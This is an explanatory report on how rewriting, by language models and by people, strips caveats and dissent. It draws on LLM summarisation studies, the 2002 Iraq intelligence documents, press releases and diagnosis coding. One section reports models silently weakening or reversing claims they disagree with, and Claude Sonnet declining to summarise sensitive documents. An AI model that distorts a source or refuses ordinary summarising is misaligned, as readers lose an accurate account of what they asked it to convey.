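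The nearest evidence from late 2026 concerns AI systems that write up research. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that runs experiments and drafts papers. People audited five finished papers, some by the team and some by a single agent, and found one error in the 618 numbers they checked. They mostly found overreach, in one or two sentences per paper. One abstract, for example, made a claim about "linear classifiers" in general when the experiment had tested only one. Five papers is a small sample, but checking them only by comparing their figures with the source would have found almost nothing wrong.

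Models can get numbers wrong and overstate findings when they summarise studies. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model that drafted updates to lymphoma guidelines took the wrong data from studies 15 times. A Gemini model made fewer errors but was especially prone to treating early-phase results as grounds for standard care. Both tended to call modest effects "practice-changing". How a guideline turns findings into advice can determine which treatment a patient gets.

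### How sure a rewritten sentence sounds

Belem and colleagues set scope aside and measured certainty. For each original text and its rewrite, they define

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer. The rate of certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ is not zero.

The researchers couldn't measure c directly from the text, so they used a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as a judge. It compared the two texts without being told which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and treated contradictory answers as ties. They also recruited people to rate 240 of the pairs, and 129 people passed the quality checks. These raters agreed with one another only weakly, but the judge's answers correlated more strongly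 with their average rating than a typical rater's did (0.47 against 0.34).

Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote each finding for *The New York Times* and simplified each X-ray sentence for a patient.

Depending on the model, certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 44.3% to 75.3% of the newspaper versions. The rates for X-ray sentences were lower, at 24.3% to 38.3% for paraphrases and 12.5% to 26.8% for simplified versions. The instructions could explain part of that gap. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included the instruction to "avoid copying phrases from the provided text", which makes it harder to keep a hedge unchanged. The X-ray prompts did not include it, but neither did the newspaper prompt,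 which produced the highest rates.

The headline figure of 75% counts every shift the judge detected, however slight. If only the "clearly" answers count, the rate for newspaper versions falls to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Some of the slight shifts are probably noise. In a preliminary test on 100 pairs that the researchers built to sound equally certain, an earlier version of the judge reported a difference in 13.

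However, noise would not explain why most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Four of the five still raised it more often than they lowered it under the stricter count. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception, since it lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. The models raised certainty most often in tentative text. On the least certain scientific findings, four models did so in 50% to 75% of cases. A sentence like "the supplier will probably deliver" is tentative in the same way.

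Shorter rewrites gained certainty more often, perhaps because hedges take up space. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised the certainty of about half the newspaper versions. One original stated that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors could help wounds regrow tissue, and Claude Haiku 4.5 began its version with "Scientists have discovered that", which is a much stronger claim but no shorter. Newspaper style explains some of this, but human journalists' versions of the same findings had a distortion rate of only 23.9%. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had other information and were not following the same instructions.

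Larger models preserved certainty better in some cases. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the newspaper sentences, compared with 74.8% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than the smallest version in its family.

The rates were lower when models condensed whole documents, as most office summaries do. When the five models paraphrased or summarised complete abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For full X-ray reports, the rate of change was only 2% to 5%. The researchers have not validated this version of the judge against human ratings. Because it compares only claims that appear in both texts, it also can't detect a caveat that was dropped along with its claim.

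### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round and the rates then levelled off. For X-ray sentences, the share that sounded surer than the original kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that share rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five, while the share that sounded less sure stayed roughly flat.

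One sentence began as "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs). In later versions, the wording changed to "may be present" and finally to "are present". Each change is small enough that a reader comparing one version with the next might accept it.

The X-ray sentences may have drifted for longer because they started with more hedges and similar markers, 4.84 per 100 words against 1.54 in the scientific findings. The researchers had picked half of the X-ray sentences for containing at least one. An office text that goes through several rounds of AI rewriting might behave like either kind. The experiment was simpler than the chains other researchers have built, because one model repeated one task and nobody read the text in between.

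### Instructions that help and instructions that backfire

Peters and Chin-Yee found that adding "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to the request made models more likely to generalize conclusions, with odds 1.9 times those under the simple request. DeepSeek's count of generalized conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Another prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

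Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop thinking of one. They present this as untested speculation, and the explanation may be more mundane. For instance, a model might respond to a demand for accuracy with a more authoritative style, which in science includes many generics.

Belem and colleagues got better results when they explicitly asked models to preserve certainty. They added three instructions to the scientific tasks in turn: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (make things up), and preserve "the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for newspaper versions. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally, and only the third brought the two roughly into balance.

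That helps an organization worried about systematic overconfidence, but it is less useful to the analyst, who has only one draft and still faces a roughly 40% chance that its certainty will shift in either direction. Similarly, a prompt that told the model to include every number, date and exclusion might protect scope limits, but neither paper tested one.

Some prompts unintentionally encourage models to drop caveats. The prompt in *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* includes instructions to preserve "essential context and nuance" and, three lines later, to avoid "unnecessary qualifiers". The wording alone doesn't prove that the summaries lost anything important. But a company that puts "be concise, no filler" in its standard prompt makes much the same request and leaves the model to decide which qualifiers are necessary.

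### Does temperature 0 help?

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses the next piece of text. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable piece. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, and they recommend it for high-stakes summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making text sound more certain.

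The results may conflict because the two measures depend on different words. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote a scientific abstract's conclusion that vitamin D and exercise "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat to say that they "significantly reduced" it. Belem and colleagues list this as an overconfident rewrite, but its past tense would make it a restricted claim under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding. Conversely, Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overgeneralized claims they found still contained a "may" or a "suggests". A model at temperature 0 might therefore keep the source's tense and numbers but choose a more confident verb, in which case both results would be right.

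That is only a guess, and the experiments differ in other ways. One used summaries of whole abstracts, the other rewrites of single sentences. Belem and colleagues compared temperatures 0 and 1, not 0.7, after excluding the least probable words. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature only for models they reached through a programming interface, which excludes ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and the later Claude models. Someone could settle much of this with a small experiment that runs the same abstracts through the same models at several temperatures and scores every output both ways.

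For now, it looks reasonable to use temperature 0 to make summaries repeatable, but not to rely on it to protect caveats. Many chat products also don't let users change the setting.

### When a summary adds doubt

Models can also weaken a claim, especially one that conflicts with what they would otherwise treat as true. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents in each pair differed only in that one made a claim the models accept and the other a claim they reject. The researchers then asked for summaries and counted how often the summaries kept each claim intact.

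Every model with the usual chat-assistant training reported the rejected claims less faithfully. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models sometimes changed "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges", adding a hedge that was not in the source. Claude Sonnet often declined to summarise a sensitive document, which the user would at least notice. The worst case is a summary that reverses the claim without any sign of it. One version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, did this to 46.9% of the documents that made rejected claims on safety-related topics, such as health misinformation.

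This seems to clash with Belem and colleagues, who found no meaningful link between a model's agreement with a finding and how the model changed the finding's certainty. But they used ordinary published findings, few of which a model would reject outright. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found almost no gap on topics where the models had no firm view, at least when asked directly for a summary. A supplier's delivery date is presumably such a topic. The risk is greater for a safety officer's report that contradicts the accepted view, or a record of what a patient believes about a vaccine.

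### Meetings and other workplace documents

To test for the problem in the supplier example, researchers would list every condition and objection in a set of meetings, email threads or contracts, then count how many appear in an AI summary. The closest existing tests measure something else, and some score summaries in ways that would hide missing conditions and objections.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) tests AI-written minutes. Its annotators treat the human minutes as the authority on what was worth recording, so a true statement that the human left out counts as "non_salient". If the finance director objects to a contract and the human minute-taker doesn't write it down, an AI summary gets no credit for including the objection and no penalty for omitting it.

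Human minutes are an unreliable standard for completeness. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scored human reference summaries on how many key facts they covered. Meeting summaries scored 15.1 and screenplay summaries 49.1, and human summaries overall scored lower than the weakest small model in the study. An AI summary may well keep more of a meeting than a colleague's notes would. But the score covers facts in general, and a summary could include every decision and still leave out the conditions attached to them.

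Faithfulness scores can also fail to detect lost caveats. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) accept a summary sentence as consistent with its source even if it leaves out some or all of the specific details, or replaces specific terms with broader ones. These rules are sensible for catching invented facts, but under them a summary of the supplier draft could fail to mention the excluded plant and still pass as faithful.

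The evidence on dissent is somewhat better, though it comes from public consultations rather than offices. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life, and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Every model's summary represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Some of this is hard to avoid, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has to favour the common ones. But in a meeting of six, the one person who disagrees may be the only one who has read the contract, so a summary that plays down their objection could leave out important information.

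Leaving out one true fact can change a decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of another supplier, which has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections is accurate but could still lead a buyer to the wrong choice.

In one experiment, small language models chose between three options after a scripted group discussion, using only a compressed record of it. Some records were summaries written by a model told to keep each piece of evidence with its "conditions, uncertainty, and disagreements". Using these summaries, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 72.0% of the time, nearly as often as with all the facts (73.1%). Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly only 58.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% with all the facts and 63.4% with facts picked at random. Both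 models are small and dated, and the experiment scored decisions without counting which caveats survived, but a company could run the same comparison on its own summariser before trusting a prompt.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much a summary removed and how easily a reader could recover it. A meeting summary might do the same by ending with a line such as "Omits two objections and one condition; see transcript, 14:20". The reader would then know that the objections and the condition existed and where to find them.

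## Rewriting for a wider audience: the 2002 Iraq estimates and scientific press releases

People were cutting caveats from documents they rewrote for outsiders long before language models could do the rewriting. The best-documented cases come from the autumn of 2002, when the US and British governments each turned secret assessments of Iraq's weapons into a public document. Inquiries later obtained the secret and public versions and questioned officials who had worked on them. Their reports let readers compare the wording line by line and examine why it changed, which is rarely possible for a slide or a board paper.

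### The US estimate and the white paper

A National Intelligence Estimate states the US intelligence agencies' joint view of a subject. The agencies finished one on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the start of October 2002. Three days later, about a week before Congress was due to vote on using force, the Director of Central Intelligence published an unclassified white paper that also served as the estimate's public version.

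The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two texts. Both had a "key judgments" section that summarised the main findings, and the two sections were almost identical in layout and substance, so the differences are easy to find.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
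| Production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of" four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents, probably including" the same four |
| Stocks | "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
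| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", because of Iraqi deception | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |

Both versions of the sentence on production contain a hedge, but "we assess" applied to the whole claim that Iraq had resumed production. "Probably" applies only to which agents Iraq was making, so the rewritten sentence states the resumption itself as fact.

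The white paper kept the "probably" in the sentence on stocks but left out the source note, so readers could tell that the agencies were uncertain but not that they had little specific information. The sentence on concealment changed most. In the estimate, the agencies admitted how little they could see and blamed Iraqi deception for it. The white paper mentioned only the deception, so readers saw another accusation against Iraq instead of a gap in the agencies' knowledge.

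The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) counts five key findings that lost the words "we judge" or "we assess". "We judge" is a weak caveat on its own, because it only marks a claim as something the agencies inferred rather than observed, without giving a likelihood or describing the evidence. In several of these sentences, though, it was the only caveat.

### From named agencies to "most analysts"

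The estimate named those who dissented. The Department of Energy thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were probably not for its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's intelligence director disagreed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological agents, because the new drone's small size suggested it was meant for reconnaissance.

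In the white paper, these became disagreements between "most" analysts or specialists and, in the case of the tubes, "some" others. The white paper left out the State Department's view on the nuclear programme, the note that had pointed readers to it, and the Air Force's footnote. The word "some" suggests a few stray sceptics and hides the dissenters' expertise. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the Department of Energy had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. A reader who had known that might well have sided with the minority.

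The word "most" was already doubtful in the classified text. The "most agencies" that linked the tubes to a nuclear programme were the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect intelligence but don't analyse it from all sources. The four agencies that did all-source analysis were evenly split. On the drones, "most analysts" seems to have been wrong. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the Senate committee's finding that most analysts believed the aircraft were for conventional missions.

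The white paper also left out a box that rated the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces it. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use them, whether he would attack the United States covertly and whether he would share them with al-Qaida. Without the box, the public couldn't see that the agencies were much less sure about what Iraq would do than about whether it had these weapons.

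### How the officials explained the changes

Work on the white paper began before work on the classified estimate. In May 2002, after a meeting at the White House, the CIA's deputy director wanted a public paper on Iraq's weapons, and a senior intelligence officer for the region had a CIA analyst draft one. Nobody set a deadline, so the work went slowly. By the time the officer decided the draft needed a proper set of key judgments, other staff were already writing the estimate at the request of several senators. His office then took the estimate's key judgments, removed what it could not publish and put the rest into the white paper.

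Senate staff asked him why "we judge" and "we assess" were missing. He read them a note he had sent the analyst in May, which praised the draft and suggested avoiding the first person. He had not known whether the paper would come out under the agencies' name or as a US government document, and in the second case it would be unclear who "we" were. He had recommended the change "purely for stylistic reasons", and he thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was an assessment.

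The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that removing the caveats from the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to a public that could not read the original. It also found that leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies had given readers an incomplete picture of the debate, and that one key judgment conveyed a threat to the United States that was inconsistent with the classified text.

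That last conclusion concerned the phrase "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland," which someone had added to the white paper's version of a passage on how Iraq could deliver biological agents. The classified estimate discussed attacks on the United States in a separate passage and with a condition: Iraq would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide recalled that neither the Director of Central Intelligence nor the official who had overseen the estimate knew, when asked, who had added the phrase.

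### The British dossier

The British government published its own dossier on 24 September 2002, three weeks after Prime Minister Tony Blair commissioned it. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, took charge of the text. The committee had never produced a public document before.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, prints extracts from the dossier next to the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments.

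| JIC assessment | Dossier |
|---|---|
| "Intelligence remains limited", and much of the paper rests on judgment (9 September) | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities" |
| "Although there is very little intelligence", Iraq is judged to be pursuing a nuclear weapons programme (15 March) | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |
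| Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20–45 minutes" (9 September) | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes of an order to use them" |

The JIC had written the assessment of 9 September to help the armed forces plan for ways Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons. For that purpose, it made sense to assume, as a precaution, that Iraq had them. Butler's committee found that the dossier repeated these precautionary judgments in shortened form, with points run together and caveats dropped. For example, the claim about 45 minutes appeared beside statements about Saddam's willingness to use the weapons.

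In the secret assessments, the warnings about thin intelligence were in the body of the text, not in the key judgments at the front. Butler's committee thought that experienced readers would have found them there and allowed for them. The public had only the dossier. It opened with a chapter on the role of intelligence, which explained that the need to protect sources limited how much detail the government could publish. That was true, but the committee thought it might have led readers to assume that fuller and firmer evidence lay behind the text. Like a boilerplate disclaimer, the chapter gave a general warning where readers needed a specific one, and it may have made them more confident in the dossier's claims.

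The committee called the missing warnings "a serious weakness". It also concluded that the dossier's judgments went to "the outer limits of the intelligence available" but not beyond them, and that its statements generally reflected earlier assessments fairly. A writer can therefore keep each claim within the evidence and still leave readers with too strong an impression overall.

The Iraq Inquiry, a later and much longer British investigation, agreed with Butler that it had been a mistake to combine the JIC's assessment with the case for a policy. In its view, an assessment uses careful language so that nobody puts more weight on the evidence than it can bear, while an argument arranges the evidence to support a conclusion. The inquiry also criticised the dossier for using "programme" both for Iraq's real effort to extend a missile's range and for nuclear work that was not a programme in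 any meaningful sense. A search for missing hedges would not catch this problem, because a broad noun can remove a limit on a claim's scope even if every "may" and "probably" stays in place.

How well a phrase such as "we judge" conveys uncertainty depends on what else the writer could have written. The problem with the US white paper was that it left the phrase out. In London, specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff objected that "we judge" was too strong for the 45-minute claim and wanted "intelligence suggests" instead, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

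### Style, secrecy, brevity or advocacy?

The style explanation is more credible than it sounds, because the note about avoiding "we" dates from May, months before the senators asked for an estimate. The officer can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. But a writer can avoid "we" and still express doubt. An official white paper on Iraq's weapons from February 1998 used "we" only once and still included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 white paper used "most analysts assess", but only where agencies disagreed, so several judgments that no agency disputed looked like facts.

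Part of the dissent was lost because of secrecy. Officials told the Senate committee that they never disclose disagreements between agencies in public documents, because the country concerned might learn which cover story would be believed. If Iraq knew that a US agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could say so whether or not it was true. The concern is reasonable, but the white paper disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could find the cover story there anyway. Naming the Department of Energy would have made the story more convincing to both the Iraqi government and American voters.

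The officials had a better case for leaving out their judgments about when Saddam would use his weapons. They had little confidence in those judgments, and one official said that publishing them would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". They also pointed out that the white paper's brief covered only what Iraq possessed.

Saving space explains very little of why these caveats were dropped. The sentence on biological agents lost the three words "We judge that" but gained six about the US homeland. The British dossier replaced "Intelligence remains limited" with a longer and more reassuring passage.

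The remaining factor is advocacy, as both governments wanted support for a tougher policy on Iraq. Britain's foreign secretary told Butler's committee that the dossier was meant to "make a case for the world to recognise the importance of the issue", whereas the JIC's chairman had told an earlier inquiry that it was not designed to make a case for anything. The people who wrote the dossier and the people who used it apparently understood its purpose differently. In the US, Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* cites a July 2002 draft of the white paper, older than the estimate it supposedly summarised, as evidence of a campaign to build public support for an invasion. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Senate committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, as saying that the changes "broke all in one direction".

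Some changes made the white paper less alarming, which suggests that the editing was not meant only to frighten the public. The Carnegie Endowment lists several alarming claims that were left out, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and the claim that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. The white paper also softened the passage on the tubes in one respect, changing "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear effort to a matter "of significant concern".

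The fact that the cuts made Iraq look more threatening is also weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Nearly every sentence in the estimate asserted a threat, so most of its caveats limited how threatening Iraq appeared. Deleting them for any reason, including a dislike of the word "we", would have made the text more alarming. Likewise, every cut in the supplier example favoured the supplier because the forecast was already favourable.

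The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments, although Kerr notes that three Democratic senators disagreed. That finding is about the analysts' judgments, so it doesn't settle who edited the white paper or why. In Britain, Butler's committee saw no evidence that anyone had knowingly embellished the dossier, and found no deliberate distortion in the JIC's assessments.

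Style and secrecy probably account for many of the individual deletions, and the pressure to make a case helps explain why nobody restored the caveats. The phrase about the US homeland is harder to excuse, because neither a style rule nor a need for secrecy would lead an editor to add a threat.

### Errors that came before the rewriting

The secret versions were flawed too. "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" appeared without a caveat in both the white paper and the classified key judgments. Troops who entered Iraq in 2003 found no significant stocks of either. According to Kerr, the Senate committee concluded that the sentence overstated what the agencies knew and even what their own analysts judged.

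This caveat had been lost inside the classified document. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that the sentence would have been more accurate with one of the caveats from the body of the estimate, such as "we assess". A State Department analyst said the key judgments did not reflect "what was in the back of the book", which mattered because many readers never get that far. The agencies had written the estimate in about three weeks, when such work normally takes months. Several analysts thought more time would have improved the wording, but most did not think it would have changed their main conclusions.

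Restoring everything the white paper left out would have had mixed effects. The dissents would have given readers good reason to doubt the nuclear claims, but the confidence box, which listed the agencies' high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, would have made readers more certain that those weapons existed when they did not.

In Britain, Butler's committee found that the JIC generally reported the underlying intelligence correctly, with the 45-minute report as an exception. It also described how caveats could disappear from one secret assessment to the next, even when specialists were writing only for each other. The JIC usually labelled its worst-case estimates as such, but later assessments tended to drop the label. The committee saw a risk that these estimates, "shorn of their caveats", would become the prevailing wisdom.

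Nobody can say whether better public documents would have changed the decision to invade. Senior US officials were asserting that Iraq had these weapons before the agencies finished the estimate. The two cases are famous partly because the claims turned out to be wrong. Governments rarely hold inquiries into a public summary that dropped its caveats but was right, so the Iraq documents show how caveats get lost but not how often.

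### University press releases

Research on press releases can give an idea of how often rewriting removes caveats. A university press office rewrites a scientific paper for journalists, who then rewrite the release for the public. All three texts usually survive, so they can be compared.

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 health-related releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper did, whether or not the paper itself was right.

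They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims of cause and effect from studies that had only found a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They ranked causal claims on a scale of wording and counted each step up as an exaggeration. For example, a paper might report that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, while the press release says it "might increase" the risk and the newspaper says it "increases" the risk.

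| Type of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of what readers might blame on journalists was therefore already in the university's press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, note that scientists approve their universities' releases. Their approval is evidently a weak safeguard, perhaps because they know the limits of their work so well that they don't notice when a release leaves them out.

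The 2014 figures are observational, so they don't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may be independently tempted to overstate the same findings. But the gaps are large, and a journalist with an hour to file a story has an obvious reason to follow the release.

Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that press releases need bold wording to get into the news, as press officers might argue. Among releases about correlations, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The data are still consistent with a real advantage of up to 22 percentage points, which would matter to a press officer.

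The researchers also looked for explicit caveats, such as a statement that a study can't show cause and effect. Few releases had one, but news stories were more likely to include a caveat when the release did. Releases that put a caveat on a causal claim got coverage 69% of the time, against 51% for those without. With so few such releases, this is weak evidence that caveats attract journalists, but it doesn't suggest that caveats deter them.

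A trial can test this better because the researchers decide which releases get the cautious wording. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, worked with nine press offices and divided 312 releases into four groups. One was a control. In the second, they matched the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence. In the third, they added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The fourth had both changes. They found no evidence that the caveats reduced news coverage, and news stories were more likely to include caveats when the releases contained them. However, press offices also used cautious wording in releases outside the groups meant to have it, which made the groups harder to compare.

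Press offices may be able to improve without a trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the 2014 research, although a comparison over time can't show that the research caused the drop. Its authors believe that most exaggeration is unintentional and comes from wanting to be "impactful, clear and accessible". The intelligence officer who asked for a draft without "we" could have explained his request in a similar way.

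### What carries over to AI drafts

Many companies have almost the same style rule, telling staff or their AI systems to keep "I" and "we" out of formal documents. The supplier draft included the caveat "I could not open the supplier's latest accounts". An editor who removes first-person sentences will remove that one, and it is the caveat the board could have acted on most easily. Rewriting it as "This forecast does not take account of the supplier's latest accounts" follows the rule and keeps the information.

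The Iraq Inquiry's distinction between assessment and argument also applies to work done with a language model, which can turn an assessment into an argument very quickly. An analyst who asks a chatbot to "make this more persuasive for the board" has asked for a different kind of document, perhaps without noticing. In 2002 that change took weeks and involved officials who could have objected. The persuasive version may be legitimate, but the board should know that it was written to persuade.

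The press-release figures suggest that the first rewrite deserves the most attention, since later writers tend to follow the text in front of them. In the supplier example, that would be the analyst's email and the slide, before the board paper. The percentages themselves don't apply to that example, because they describe press releases that British universities wrote in 2011 for journalists, who choose what to cover, whereas a finance office has to write the board paper.

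Other features of the Iraq cases have no close counterpart in an office. Foreign governments do not read most internal memos, so secrecy is seldom a reason to hide a disagreement. The law kept the public from seeing the classified estimate, while a board member can in principle ask for the original draft. But the draft may be in a chat history that only the analyst can open, and she may have deleted it.

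Human analysts wrote the caveats in the 2002 estimate, and two years later Senate staff could ask them what they had meant and what they would now change. A language model may generate "about 70%" without comparable deliberation.

Perhaps the largest difference is that an AI draft may never have had a version for specialists. The Iraq inquiries could compare a public text with a more careful private one. An analyst who asks a chatbot for "a short paragraph for the board" gets only the version for outsiders, and if it has no caveats, no earlier text shows what is missing. She can create one by asking for a full assessment, with the evidence and the gaps, before asking for the short paragraph.

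## Forms, codes and slides with no room for doubt

The officials who rewrote the Iraq estimates could have kept more caveats. A person who has to choose a diagnosis code, or pick the cause of a computer fault from a list, often cannot keep one, because the list has no entry for "probably". The caveat is then lost without anyone deciding to cut it. The documented cases concern text that people wrote, but the same limits apply when someone copies an AI draft into the same form or slide.

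### One "probable pneumonia", two records

When a patient leaves a US hospital, a coder turns the doctor's written diagnoses into codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of an international classification of diseases. The hospital uses the codes for billing, and researchers use them to count diseases. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) includes general rules for diagnoses the doctor was unsure of. The rules for inpatients are the opposite of those for outpatients.

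Suppose a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" for a patient with a cough and shortness of breath. For an inpatient whose diagnosis is still worded that way at discharge, the coder must "code the condition as if it existed or was established". For an outpatient, the coder must leave out pneumonia and record only what the doctor is sure of, such as the symptoms or an abnormal test result.

| Doctor's wording | Inpatient codes | Outpatient codes |
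|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| "Probable pneumonia" | Pneumonia | Cough, shortness of breath |
| "Pneumonia still to be ruled out" | Pneumonia | Cough, shortness of breath |
| "Either pneumonia or heart failure" | Pneumonia and heart failure | Cough, shortness of breath |

The inpatient code overstates the doctor's confidence, and the outpatient codes don't show that anyone suspected pneumonia. If doctors record "probable pneumonia" for 100 patients and 80 of them have the disease, inpatient codes will show 100 cases and outpatient codes none.

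The inpatient rule also removes differences in how certain the doctor was. Coders treat "likely", "possible" and "still to be ruled out" the same way, although few doctors would use these terms for the same probability. In the "either/or" case, the coder records two confirmed conditions even though the doctor may believe that the patient has only one.

According to the guidelines, the inpatient rule exists because the tests, follow-up plans and first treatment for a suspected condition closely resemble those for an established one. A hospital does much the same work for a probable pneumonia as for a certain one, so including the doubt in the code would rarely change the payer's decision. It might change how a researcher counts pneumonia cases, but the researcher has to use the same code.

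The rule depends on the wording at discharge, so a suspicion that doctors ruled out during the stay should not become a code. RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* explains that the rule covers the hospital's bill but not the doctor's. One stay could therefore produce a hospital bill for pneumonia and a doctor's bill for a cough. The word "probable" remains in the medical notes, where clinicians with access can find it, but people who receive only the codes can't see it.

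### Emergency diagnoses that the ward keeps

When doctors pass a patient on within the hospital, they can write down any doubt about the diagnosis, and an emergency diagnosis often deserves some. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* describes these as working diagnoses, often made under time pressure. It cites studies in which hospitals failed to confirm up to 30% of the pneumonias that emergency departments had suspected. Researchers use the term "diagnostic momentum" for cases where the ward continues with a diagnosis it should have questioned.

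Malani, Gupta and colleagues looked for diagnostic momentum in the records of 68 Michigan hospitals from January 2018 to February 2023 (*Diagnostic Momentum in Hospitalized Patients with Pneumonia and UTI*). The hospitals had treated 40,212 patients for pneumonia and 32,403 for a urinary tract infection. The researchers called a pneumonia diagnosis inappropriate unless the patient had at least two signs or symptoms and supporting chest images, and a urinary infection diagnosis inappropriate if the patient had no signs or symptoms of one. By these standards, 11.8% of the pneumonia diagnoses and 18.5% of the urinary infection diagnoses were inappropriate.

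Emergency clinicians had started antibiotics for 3,302 of the patients with an inappropriate pneumonia diagnosis. Of these, 2,974 (90.1%) received antibiotics for at least three days, the study's measure of momentum. For urinary infections, the figure was 2,511 of 3,057 (82.1%).

For both infections, the rate varied from about 54% to 100% between hospitals, so some wards stopped unnecessary treatment much more often than others. Smaller, rural and non-academic hospitals had higher rates, and programmes to control antibiotic use seemed to make little difference. Hospitals that used Cerner's records software also had higher rates than those that used Epic's. Small rural hospitals may buy different systems than large teaching hospitals do, so the forms in the software may not be the cause.

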